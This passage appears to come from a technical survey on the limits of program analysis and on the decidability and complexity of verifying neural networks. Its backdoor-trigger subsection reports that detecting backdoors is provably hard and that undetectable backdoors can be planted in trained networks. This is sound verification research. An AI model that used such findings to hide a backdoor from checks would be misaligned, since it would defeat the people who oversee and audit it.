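| Set z to 2 | positive | above 1 | {2} |
| Add 1 | positive | above 2 | {3} |
| Subtract 1 | zero or positive | above 1 | {2} |

The final value is 2, whose best sign is "positive", so sign analysis does not give the best result for this program. Both of the larger domains give the best result they can express. A smallest addition would have to be contained in both, but they share only the original signs, which are not enough.

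Removing descriptions from a domain can also make an analysis return the best description the domain allows, but there may be no most precise way to do this. Suppose a domain contains the descriptions [−2, 2], "at most 2", "at least −2" and "unknown", and a program replaces x by −x/2, dropping any fraction, and then adds 1. Starting from [−2, 2], the program's results are 0, 1 and 2, so the best description is again [−2, 2], but the analyser returns "at least −2". The analysis does return the best description if the domain contains only "unknown" and either one of "at most 2" and "at least −2". The most precise simplification would have to contain the descriptions in both of these smaller domains. Since a domain must be closed under intersection, it would then also contain [−2, 2], which restores the original domain.

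In both simplified domains, the analyser returns "unknown", which is the best result only because nothing more precise is available. The best analysis in a poor domain may therefore be less useful than a suboptimal analysis in a richer one.

### Proving that one analysis is the best

No algorithm can recognise every best analysis, but it may be possible to prove that a particular analysis is the best. Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a proof system for this. Each statement in it means that analysing a program p from a description a returns b, and that b is the best description of p's real results from a. The system has rules for single instructions, branches, sequences and loops.

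The rule for sequences needs an extra condition, because combining the best description of each program may not give the best description of the sequence. The user must show that the final description is the best one for what the two programs produce together. It is enough to show that the first program produces every value its description covers. Either way, the user must reason about the program's real behaviour, which the analysis was supposed to avoid.

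The basic rule for loops applies if the analysis of one pass from a description a is the best possible and its result lies inside a. Then a is the best description of everything the loop can reach from a. Another rule extends this to more precise starting descriptions. For example, Giacobazzi and Ranzato analyse a loop that starts with a positive x and subtracts 1 while x is positive. Their system proves that "zero or positive" is the best sign for x during the loop and "zero" is the best at the end.

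Everything the system proves is true, but it cannot prove every true statement. For example, "positive" is the best result for the earlier program, which adds 1 to a positive x, subtracts 1 and adds 1 again. If the program groups the first two instructions, the proof fails because the system must prove that their combined analysis is the best, which is false. If the program groups the last two instead, the proof succeeds.

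Giacobazzi and Ranzato infer from undecidability that no computable, sound system can prove every true statement of this kind. This inference needs a qualification for finite domains, because a procedure can sometimes confirm every true statement of an undecidable kind, even though it can't refute every false one. If a sign is the best one for a program's results, running the program on more and more inputs eventually produces outputs that no more precise sign covers. Those outputs, together with the soundness of the analysis, prove that the sign is the best. A search through runs can therefore confirm every best sign analysis, although it would run forever when the analysis is not the best. With intervals, the search can fail even when the result is the best, because any finite set of outputs fits in a smaller interval than [0, ∞).

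### Local completeness

Carpenter and Giacobazzi study a related property, which concerns a fixed set of inputs I. An analyser may have to replace I with its best description, which can include additional inputs. A program is locally complete for I if this makes no difference to the best description of its results:

α(f(I)) = α(f(γ(α(I)))).

Completeness, as defined earlier, requires this for every set of inputs. Local completeness is useful because an analyser loses no precision between two steps if the second is locally complete for the results the first actually produces.

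Let I be {0, 10}, whose best interval is [0, 10]. A program that returns 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever is not locally complete for I, because it returns nothing on the inputs in I but returns 100 on an input in [0, 10]. A program that returns its input unchanged is locally complete for I, because the best interval for its results is [0, 10] whether it runs on the inputs in I or on all those in [0, 10].

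Whether a program is locally complete depends only on what it computes, so Rice's theorem applies here. If the domain cannot describe I exactly and contains more than "unknown", no algorithm decides which programs are locally complete. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove the stronger result that the set of locally complete programs is productive. A set is productive if an algorithm can take any procedure that lists only members of the set and find a member that the procedure omits. No procedure can therefore list all the locally complete programs without also listing others. If I is not empty, the set of programs that are not locally complete is productive too.

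The proof uses two programs, here called P and Q, whose behavior depends on whether a machine M halts on an input w. P returns 100 if its own input is 7 and M halts on w. Q returns 100 if its own input is 7 or M halts on w. Otherwise, each program runs forever.

| | M halts | M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| P | Returns 100 only on 7: not locally complete | Never returns: locally complete |
| Q | Always returns 100: locally complete | Returns 100 only on 7: not locally complete |

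If a procedure could list all the locally complete programs, P would appear on the list exactly when M never halts. The list would therefore let us confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. Q gives the same contradiction for a list of the programs that are not locally complete. The set of machines that never halt is productive, and the two constructions show that both sets of programs are productive too.

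The condition that I is not empty matters because Q must return 100 on some member of I when M halts. Suppose instead that I is empty and the smallest description in the domain is {0}, so the analyser describes even the empty set as {0}. A program then fails to be locally complete exactly when it returns something other than 0 on the input 0. If this happens, running the program on 0 will reveal it, so an algorithm can list the programs that fail.

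### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies undecidable questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that an algorithm can check. Whether a program halts on a given input and whether it never crashes are both first-level questions. A program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped, so a search can confirm that it halts if this is true. A program never crashes if, for every input and every number of steps, it has not crashed on that input after that many steps, so a search can refute the claim that it never crashes if this is false.

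Whether a program halts on every input is a second-level question, because for every input there must be a number of steps after which the program stops. In general, no search can confirm or refute this. A program that is still running on some input after a million steps may stop later.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that local completeness is at most a second-level question of this form. For every value that the description of the results from the enlarged set is found to include, there must be a stage at which the description of the results from I includes it too. They assume that each description is a decidable set and that the domain is continuous, meaning that the best abstractions of a growing sequence of sets combine to give the best abstraction of their union. Intervals of integers satisfy both assumptions. When I is not empty, no algorithm can list either the locally complete programs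 or the others, so the question is not on the first level. Carpenter and Giacobazzi believe it is not among the hardest second-level questions, but they leave this open.

### A decidable set of representatives

Despite these results, Carpenter and Giacobazzi construct a list of locally complete programs that covers every behaviour such programs can have. Under the same assumptions about the domain, they give an algorithm that converts any program p into a locally complete program p′. On an input x, p′ does the following:

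1. If x lies outside the description of I, run p on x as usual.
2. If x lies inside it, run p on x and hold back any result n.
3. Run p on the members of I for longer and longer, and compute the best description of the results so far.
4. Return n once this description includes it. If it never does, run forever.

The third and fourth steps remove exactly the results that would make p not locally complete. If p is already locally complete, every result it can return passes the test, so p′ computes the same thing as p. Converting every program in turn therefore produces a list that contains only locally complete programs and represents every locally complete behaviour.

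A decidable set of representatives also exists. We can go through the list and pad each program with irrelevant instructions so that it is longer than all the ones before it. To check whether a given program belongs to the new set, we go through the padded list until the programs become longer than the given one.

A list can cover all the behaviours even though their programs cannot all be listed, because each behaviour has infinitely many programs and one program for each is enough. The list does not help to classify an arbitrary program, because no algorithm can determine in general whether that program computes the same thing as one on the list.

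The conversion does not contradict the theorem about compilers, since it may change what a program computes. The earlier example returns 100 only on 7, and its converted version never returns anything. The conversion repairs the program if the output on 7 was a mistake, but makes it useless if the user needed that output. Carpenter and Giacobazzi say that there is generally no such covering for the programs that are not locally complete, but they give an informal argument, not a proof.

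### Any inductive description is enough

A safety proof can succeed without the best description. For a loop, an inductive description is enough, meaning one that covers the starting states and that no pass can leave. Cousot notes that the best description of what a loop can reach is in general not computable, but that a computable over-approximation of one pass is enough to check whether a proposed description is inductive. The analyser applies the abstract version of one pass to the proposed description and checks that the result lies inside it. The amount of work does not depend on how many times the loop runs, even if it runs forever.

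The best description may not be inductive. In an example from Giacobazzi and Ranzato, x starts at −4 and a loop adds 2 while x is negative. The values at the start of each pass and at the end are −4, −2 and 0, so the best interval is [−4, 0]. This interval is not inductive because it includes −1, and adding 2 to −1 gives 1, which is outside it. The smallest inductive interval is [−4, 1], so the analyser gives [0, 1] for the final value of x, although x always ends at 0. If x can start at either −4 or −3, the final values are 0 and 1, and [0, 1] is the best interval.

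### Widening and narrowing

An analyser still has to find an inductive description. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 while x is below 100. The analyser keeps an interval for x at the loop head, where the program checks whether to repeat the loop. Without widening, the interval reaches [0, 100] only after 100 passes, and if the loop had no upper limit, the interval would grow forever.

The simple widening described earlier avoids this by replacing any bound that has moved with infinity.

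| Step | Interval at the loop head |
|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] |
| Apply one pass and include the starting value | [0, 1] |
| Widen, because the upper bound has moved | [0, ∞) |
| Apply one pass to [0, ∞) and include the starting value | [0, 100] |
| Narrow to this result | [0, 100] |
| Apply one pass again | [0, 100] |

In the fourth step, the test x < 100 reduces [0, ∞) to [0, 99], and adding 1 gives [1, 100]. Including the starting value gives [0, 100]. This interval lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is inductive and therefore sound. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so the analysis already shows that the final value lies in [100, ∞).

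Narrowing uses the result of the same pass to recover some of the lost precision. Every value that can occur at the loop head is either the starting value or the result of a pass from another such value. Since [0, ∞) covers all these values, applying a pass to it and including the starting value gives an interval that also covers them. That interval is [0, 100], so the analyser can replace [0, ∞) with it. Combined with the loop's exit condition, this shows that x is exactly 100 at the end.

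Repeated tightening might also continue forever, so a narrowing operator must limit it. A common rule allows the analyser to replace infinite bounds but not finite ones. Each interval has only two bounds, so the tightening soon stops. The analyser can stop at any point because every interval it produces is sound.

Widening can also lose precision that narrowing does not recover. If the loop's test is x ≠ 100 instead of x < 100, the program behaves exactly as before when x starts at 0, and widening again gives [0, ∞). But removing 100 from this interval leaves numbers on both sides, so the best interval after the test is still [0, ∞), and another pass gives narrowing no smaller interval to use. The interval [0, 100] is inductive here too, but the analyser does not find it. If the program uses x at the loop head as an index that must not exceed 100, the analyser raises a false alarm.

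Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite David Monniaux, who has criticised this kind of unpredictability. Widening can miss an inductive description that the domain contains, and an apparently irrelevant change to the program can alter the result. In this example, a widening that tries the program's constants before infinity would stop at [0, 100], but another program might need a bound that does not appear in its text.

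### All programs and one program

The analysis of the original loop is the best possible, because the values at the loop head are the integers from 0 to 100, which [0, 100] describes exactly. This is consistent with the undecidability theorems because they, like Rice's theorem, rule out only a single algorithm that succeeds on every program.

Another limit applies to individual programs, but it depends on the choice of proof system. If a sound proof system with algorithmically checkable proofs could prove non-halting for every machine that runs forever, an algorithm could confirm non-halting by searching through those proofs, which is impossible. So for each such system there is a particular machine M and input w for which "no value" is the best description in the first example of this section, but the system cannot prove it. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but will fail on some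 other machine.

The best interval is not always necessary or sufficient to prove that a program is safe. If x must never exceed 1,000 in the loop to 100, the interval [0, 500] is inductive and proves this as well as [0, 100] does. In the loop that starts at −4 and adds 2, x never equals −3, but no interval analysis can prove this because even the best interval, [−4, 0], includes −3. An analysis that tracks whether numbers are even or odd can prove it.

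## Decidability and complexity results for neural networks

The theorems described so far limit what algorithms can determine about programs in a universal language, which may run forever and use any amount of memory. A feedforward neural network passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers, so it always halts, uses bounded memory, and does the same amount of computation for every input. Many questions about such networks are therefore decidable, although the answers may take far too long to compute. Questions can become undecidable when a network runs in a loop with no time limit or accepts inputs of any size.

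### Checking every on/off pattern

Each unit of a feedforward network multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network this function is max(0, x). A unit is "on" if its sum is positive, and it then outputs the sum. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input, plus a constant.

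This makes verification decidable for any requirement that consists of linear inequalities. Suppose one set of inequalities describes the permitted inputs and another describes the bad outputs. For each on/off pattern, we do the following:

1. Write every unit's sum, and the network's output, as a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Require the sum to be at least 0 for each unit that is on and at most 0 for each unit that is off.
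3. Require the input to be permitted and the output to be bad.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to find an input that meets all these conditions or prove that none exists.

Any solution is an input that causes a bad output. If no pattern has a solution, the network is safe, because every input produces one of the patterns. A network has only finitely many patterns, so the procedure always halts. Its arithmetic is exact if the weights are rational.

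For example, a network might take one input x between 0 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2x). The requirement is that the sum never exceeds 1.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | ½ to 1 | 2x − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 to ½ | 1 − 2x | 1 |
| on | on | only ½ | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only ½ | 0 | 0 |

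Four short calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. But the number of on/off patterns doubles with each extra unit, so a network with four layers of 256 units has 2^1,024 patterns, about 10^308. Practical verifiers rule out many patterns at once, for example by showing that a unit is on for every permitted input, but no known algorithm is fast on every network.

### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

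Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) claim in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that verifying any non-trivial property of a neural network is undecidable. They argue that a neural network is a program and that software verification is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But Rice's theorem applies only to programming languages that can express every computation, which feedforward networks cannot do.

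The property "outputs 0 when the input is 0" is a simple counterexample. It is semantic and non-trivial, but running the network once on input 0 decides it.

The experiments by Geng and colleagues also contradict the claim, which appears only in their discussion of related work. They used Marabou, which they themselves describe as a complete verifier, on ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 1, they collected the units that were on for at least 99% of the training images and those that were off for at least 99%. Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit. Some of their other queries reached a ten-minute time limit, but this shows only that those queries needed a lot of computation.

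Some properties of ReLU networks are undecidable, however. If all computer programs are numbered, one such property is "the output on input 0 is the number of a program that halts". A network can output any chosen number, so deciding this property would solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes entirely from the property, which linear inequalities cannot express.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

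If a ReLU network is unsafe, an input that causes a bad output is a short proof of this, and we can check it by running the network. Questions whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs form the class co-NP. Verification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which means that every question in the class translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for verification would therefore give a fast algorithm for every question in co-NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

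Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact construction that proves this. It starts from a logical formula made up of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Wurm turns the formula into a network as follows:

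1. Give the network one input z for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each variable, compute 2z − 1 and 1 − 2z, and clamp both to the range from 0 to 1. The first value represents the variable and the second its negation.
3. For each clause, add the values of its three terms and clamp the sum to the same range.
4. Output the total over all clauses.

Two ReLU units can clamp a sum s to the interval [0, 1], since ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) equals 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 1 when s is greater than 1. If every input is 0 or 1, the network outputs the number of true clauses.

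The network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, but they cannot produce a higher output. Rounding each input to 1 if it is above ½, and to 0 otherwise, never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its terms already had the value 0, so it added nothing to the output. Every other clause added at most 1 before rounding and adds exactly 1 afterward. For example, with the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", the inputs 0.75, 0.25 and 0 give each clause the value 0.5, for an output of 1. Rounding them to 1, 0 and 0 makes both clauses true, for an output of 2.

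For a formula with m clauses, the network's output can reach m if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. Verifying that the output always stays below m − ½ is therefore the same as proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only 1,201 units.

Completeness describes the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built from a difficult formula. However, the hard cases are not limited to a few exceptional weights. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian, who proved that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm for exact verification is fast on average even after random noise is added to every weight. Neither result is about networks produced by training.

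### Other requirements on a fixed network

Several other requirements are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, including non-interference, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness. Non-interference requires that changing the secret part of an input never change the output. A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network that share public inputs but have separate secret inputs. Monotonicity requires, for example, that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a protected attribute never change the classification. Wurm points out that existing complete verifiers can check all three once someone translates the requirements into a form the verifiers accept.

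Exact non-interference is checkable but may not be useful. Wurm expects almost any trained network to fail it, usually by a negligible margin, because the secret will correlate with something in the training data. A more useful requirement would be that for every input in one group, there is an input in a second group with nearly the same output. Because this requirement combines "for every" with "there is", Wurm conjectures that it is harder to check than any of the three requirements above.

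The previous section classified undecidable questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. The polynomial hierarchy classifies decidable questions in the same way, but limits the size of the objects involved. Its first level includes co-NP. Wurm uses a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag to place questions about ReLU networks in this hierarchy. A formula made of linear inequalities can describe a ReLU network, and its length is proportional to the network's size, so a question's level depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in it.

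### Backdoor triggers

A network has a backdoor if there is a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, that makes it assign a chosen class to every image containing the trigger. Wurm proves that deciding whether a network has a backdoor is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if each pixel of the patch can take only finitely many values. Certifying that a network is robust around a given image is a first-level problem.

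The proof reuses the network that counts true clauses. The trigger sets one group of variables, and the rest of the input sets the others. The first class's score is the number of true clauses, and the second class's score is fixed at m − ½, where m is the total number of clauses. A trigger therefore forces the second class exactly when no assignment to the remaining variables satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the first group has such a setting is a standard problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

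A robustness verifier can check one proposed backdoor trigger at a time. Checking every trigger would eventually show whether a network has a backdoor, but a patch of 25 pixels with 256 grey levels has 2^200 possible values. Wurm shows that no method can always give the right answer after polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most complexity theorists doubt. Heuristic searches for triggers are still useful, but a failed search does not prove that there is no backdoor.

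Many such tools let pixel values vary continuously so that they can follow gradients, and Wurm shows that this changes the problem. In the counting network, an input of exactly ½ gives both a variable and its negation the value 0, which no true-or-false assignment can do. For the single clause "u or not u or u", which is always true, this input reduces the count to 0 and so acts as a trigger, although neither 0 nor 1 does. Wurm suggests that this may help explain why such tools sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. Whether the continuous version is also complete for the second level is an open problem.

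These are worst-case results. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a different kind of result, that under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. Wurm's result needs no cryptographic assumption and covers the general detection problem rather than networks with a particular kind of planted backdoor.

### Uncertain weights

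So far, the weights have been exact constants. In practice, memory faults can change them, and analog chips store them only approximately. Verification may therefore have to check whether some choice of weights within given tolerances can produce a bad output on some permitted input.

Wurm proves that verification becomes much harder when the weights are uncertain, even for networks whose units output their sums unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network is linear, and linear programming answers all the usual verification questions quickly. With uncertain weights, a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by two unknown numbers, so the conditions are no longer linear. Verification is then complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is decidable, but researchers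 know of no way to reduce it to a linear program with on/off variables of reasonable size, the method many complete verifiers use.

A network can encode such a system in its weights. For example, to encode ab = 1, we fix the input at 1 and give the first connection weight a and the next weight b. The first unit then has the value a, and the second has the value ab. We define the output as bad when the second unit equals 1, so a bad output occurs exactly if suitable weights exist. Wurm combines many such products with sums such as a + b = c. To use the same number in several equations, he lets two connections share one stored weight, as happens in networks that reuse weights.

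The result holds even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows, so more accurate hardware does not remove the difficulty. It also holds for ReLU networks. The complexity is unknown if each weight serves only one connection or if only one weight is uncertain. The construction relies on exact equations, so it does not establish the same complexity for a requirement with a safety margin.

### Smooth activation functions

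Networks may also use smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1). On/off patterns don't reduce these networks to linear programs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects their verification to a question Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable. Tarski asked whether they remain decidable if they may also contain e^x, and this was still unknown in 2023.

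Isac and colleagues prove that exact verification is decidable for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic function called NLReLU if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. NLReLU is ln(max(0, x) + 1), and a network with constant weights can use it to express multiplication. Applying NLReLU to a − 1 gives ln a when a is at least 1, so for three such numbers a, b and c, the network's outputs satisfy the linear condition ln a + ln b = ln c exactly when ab = c. A positive answer would also make verification decidable for networks that use only the sigmoid, but the converse might not hold.

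The difficulty is confined to borderline cases. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region and the output must never exceed 0. A verifier can divide the region into ever smaller cells, bound the output on each, and test more and more individual inputs. The bounds eventually prove the network safe if its largest output is below 0, and a test eventually finds a violation if it is above 0. The procedure runs forever only if the largest output is exactly 0. With a fixed error tolerance, the verifier can stop in this case too. Earlier work cited by Isac and colleagues shows that finding the largest output to within such a tolerance is NP-complete, the same level of difficulty as for ReLU networks.

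Smooth activation functions can also prevent a best description from existing. When a ReLU network's inputs lie in a bounded region defined by linear inequalities, its possible input-output pairs form finitely many flat-sided pieces, one for each activation pattern. These pieces have a best polyhedron, and listing the patterns is one way to compute it. The graph of tanh between 0 and 1 has no best polygon because, as with the disk, another tangent line can always tighten the polygon. For example, the tangents at 0 and 1 meet at a height of about 0.59, where the curve is at about 0.53, so another tangent can cut off this corner. The graph would have no best polygon even if Tarski's question had a positive answer.

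### Recurrent agents

A recurrent network keeps some values in memory and uses them with its next input. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study agents controlled by such networks in environments where more than one next state is possible. They assume that both the agents and the environment can be described by finitely many linear inequalities and on/off choices, as ReLU networks can.

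Verification is decidable if the requirement covers a fixed number of steps. A verifier can write out the conditions for each step, link them and solve them as one problem. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time may grow much faster. Hosseini and colleagues checked a limit on the angle of a simulated lunar lander controlled by a recurrent network with two layers of 32 units. The check took at most 0.1 seconds for one step and between 396 and 553 seconds for ten.

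If the requirement has no time limit, verification is undecidable. The proof relies on earlier work, including a 1995 paper in which Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. Hosseini and colleagues use an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation. No algorithm can determine, for every agent in this environment, whether a certain part of its action will ever exceed a given threshold.

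The simulation works because one number can store a whole stack of bits. A number q between 0 and 1 represents the stack in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit.

- To add a bit b to the top, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, clamp 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1.
- To remove the top bit b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

A recurrent network with ReLU units can carry out these operations, and two such stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine. But each stored bit uses two binary digits of q, so a stack of 1,000 bits needs 2,000 digits. The undecidability therefore depends on unlimited precision as well as unlimited time.

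As with ordinary loops, an inductive description can still prove that a particular agent is safe forever. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, a network stores a value z that starts at 0. At each step it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. It adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to z and replaces any negative result with 0. An interval analysis that ignores the link between the two terms allows z to rise by 1 per step, so after three steps it cannot rule out that z exceeds 2. But x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂, so the amount added is never positive and z stays at 0. The description "z = 0" is therefore inductive and proves that z never exceeds 2, however long the network runs.

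The problem is undecidable even when the network has no memory. Hosseini and colleagues found an error in an earlier undecidability proof for memoryless agents. The error was to claim that finitely many ReLU units can form a function with jumps. Any finite combination of ReLU units is continuous, because ReLU itself is continuous. The conclusion still holds, because each step of a recurrent network is a feedforward computation. If the environment stores the memory values and returns them at the next step, a memoryless agent can perform the same computation as a recurrent one.

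### ReLU controllers in a feedback loop

Korda (2022) proves in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for a linear system with a feedforward ReLU controller. A system is globally asymptotically stable if it approaches a target state from every starting state and stays close to the target whenever it starts close enough.

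The proof is short because earlier work had proved the same result for saturated linear systems, which apply a linear function to the state at each step and then clamp every component to [−1, 1]. The clamped value of x is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, so a small ReLU network can reproduce any such system exactly. An algorithm that decided stability for ReLU controllers would therefore also decide it for saturated linear systems.

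Undecidability here also comes from combining unlimited time with unlimited precision. A verifier can compute what the controller does in any fixed number of steps, but stability depends on all future steps.

Korda also gives a method that can prove stability in individual cases. It searches for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls at each step by at least the squared distance from the target. Since the total fall cannot exceed V's starting value, the distances must shrink to zero. For example, if x is halved at each step and the target is 0, then V(x) = 2x² works because it falls from 2x² to 0.5x², a drop of 1.5x², which is at least the required x².

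The search uses semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, to look for a polynomial V of limited degree. If the search succeeds, the system is stable. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, and the user can try a higher degree. Because stability is undecidable, no algorithm can calculate in advance how high a degree is enough for each stable system. If one could, a failed search up to that degree would prove instability, and stability would be decidable. Korda nevertheless demonstrated the method on systems with up to 50 state variables and on networks with several hundred units and up to 30 layers.

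### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of vertices joined by edges. Each layer computes a new value for every vertex from its own value and the sum of its neighbours' values, and in some networks also from the sum of all vertices' values. The same network can process graphs of any size. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) ask whether a network gives a particular classification to some vertex of some graph, or to every vertex of every graph.

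If the graphs have at most a fixed number of vertices, and each vertex starts with one of finitely many labels, verification is decidable because a verifier can run the network on every graph. There are about 10^33 directed graphs with ten vertices and two possible labels, so this is rarely practical. With no limit on size, the search can still confirm that some graph gets a given classification, but it never ends if none does. The undecidability here comes from unlimited input size, since each run of the network takes a fixed number of layers.

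Decidability also depends on the activation function. Benedikt and colleagues obtain decidability results for graph neural networks whose activation functions level off in both directions, such as a ReLU capped at 1. They do this by translating the networks into logical formulas that can count and compare numbers of neighbours. Only some of these results hold for ordinary ReLU. With rational weights, a function that levels off can give each vertex only finitely many values, whereas an ordinary ReLU unit can store the exact number of neighbours, however large.

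Restricting the graphs can also make verification decidable. Benedikt and colleagues report that Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved one broad verification problem for graph networks undecidable, but another decidable if the number of neighbours per vertex is bounded. In a network that sums only over neighbours, the result for a vertex after three layers depends only on vertices up to three steps away. If each vertex has at most four neighbours, at most 85 vertices can matter, so only finitely many arrangements need checking. Another group found that verification is PSPACE-complete for a restricted class of networks with clamped ReLU and whole-number weights. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the time needed may grow faster.

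### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process sequences of tokens such as words or parts of words. Researchers have analysed them with logics similar to those used for graph networks, but Benedikt and colleagues note that this work does not focus on the boundary between decidable and undecidable problems. For some important cases, simple arguments are enough to determine decidability.

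Suppose a transformer accepts at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and runs on a computer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits. There are about 10^4,699 possible inputs, and a verifier could in principle run the network on each. If the transformer generates text by repeatedly adding its most likely next token and dropping the oldest one when the window is full, a verifier can also determine whether a given token ever appears. Each window determines the next, and there are finitely many possible windows, so the process must eventually repeat.

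Whether a transformer system ever stops can become undecidable if the surrounding software gives the transformer unlimited external memory. A universal Turing machine has a finite table of rules, and a fixed network can reproduce any finite table. At each step, the software could give the network the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, then carry out the change the network returns. The combined system can run any program, so no algorithm can determine for every starting memory whether the system will ever stop. The network itself is finite and fully checkable, and the undecidability comes from unlimited time and external memory.

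Transformers use exponentials to calculate how much weight each token gives to the others. With exact arithmetic, formulas over the real numbers with exponentiation can describe a whole fixed-length transformer with ReLU units. Exact verification over continuous inputs is therefore decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, meaning that an algorithm can decide the truth of every first-order statement about the real numbers with exponentiation.

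### Finite-width arithmetic

Real computers store each number in a limited number of bits, which removes some of these causes of undecidability. A recurrent network with 32 memory values of 32 bits each has at most 2^1,024 memory states. If its environment also has finitely many states, a verifier can in principle check every combination of their states, even for a requirement with no time limit. The same argument applies to a ReLU controller in a feedback loop. Exponentials are no obstacle either, because the computer calculates a definite rounded value for each of finitely many inputs.

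Some causes of undecidability remain even when precision is limited. A graph network can still receive infinitely many different graphs, and a transformer with unlimited external memory can simulate any program even though each of its own calculations uses few bits.

Finite-precision arithmetic does not make verification easy either. Wurm cites work by Eric Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who studied feedforward networks in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. They found that verification is PSPACE-complete if the requirements concern the bits of the numbers. PSPACE contains the polynomial hierarchy, so this problem is at least as hard as verifying a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, and probably harder. However, the comparison is not direct, because requirements about bits can express things that linear inequalities cannot. Rounding also changes what a network computes, so a proof for exact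 arithmetic may not hold for the network that actually runs.

The table lists the main results. All the decidable problems in it may be too expensive to solve in practice.

| System | Question | Status | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward ReLU network | Is every permitted input safe? | Decidable, co-NP-complete | Exact arithmetic, fixed weights, linear requirement |
| Feedforward ReLU network | Is there a backdoor trigger? | Decidable, complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Finitely many values for each part of the trigger |
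| Linear or ReLU network with uncertain weights | Can permitted weights and inputs cause a bad output? | Decidable, complete for the existential theory of the reals | Exact arithmetic, some weights used twice |
| Network combining ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | Is every permitted input safe? | Decidable exactly if Tarski's exponential problem is | Exact arithmetic |
| Network with sigmoid or tanh | How large can the output be? | NP-complete | Bounded inputs, fixed error tolerance |
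| Recurrent agent | Is it safe for a fixed number of steps? | Decidable | Piecewise-linear agent and environment |
| Recurrent agent | Will it ever pass a threshold? | Undecidable | Unlimited time and precision |
| Linear system with a ReLU controller | Is it globally asymptotically stable? | Undecidable | Unlimited time and precision |
| Graph network | Does any vertex of any graph get a given classification? | Decidable for some classes, undecidable for others | Unlimited graph size |
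| Transformer with a fixed window | Will it ever produce a given token? | Decidable | Finite-width arithmetic, most likely token always chosen |
| Transformer with external memory | Will it ever stop? | Undecidable | Unlimited time and external memory |
| Feedforward network in finite-width arithmetic | Does it meet a requirement about bits? | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Fixed-point or floating-point numbers |

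## Proofs that no procedure can certify every AI system

The decidability results for neural networks depend on the kind of network, how long it runs and how much it can store. Several authors have tried to prove the broader claim that no procedure can certify advanced AI systems, whatever their design. They mostly reuse classical theorems about programs, with "safe" or "aligned" (behaving as the designers intend) as the property. The main dispute is therefore over what these theorems imply for a system that somebody wants to deploy.

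### Predicting harm

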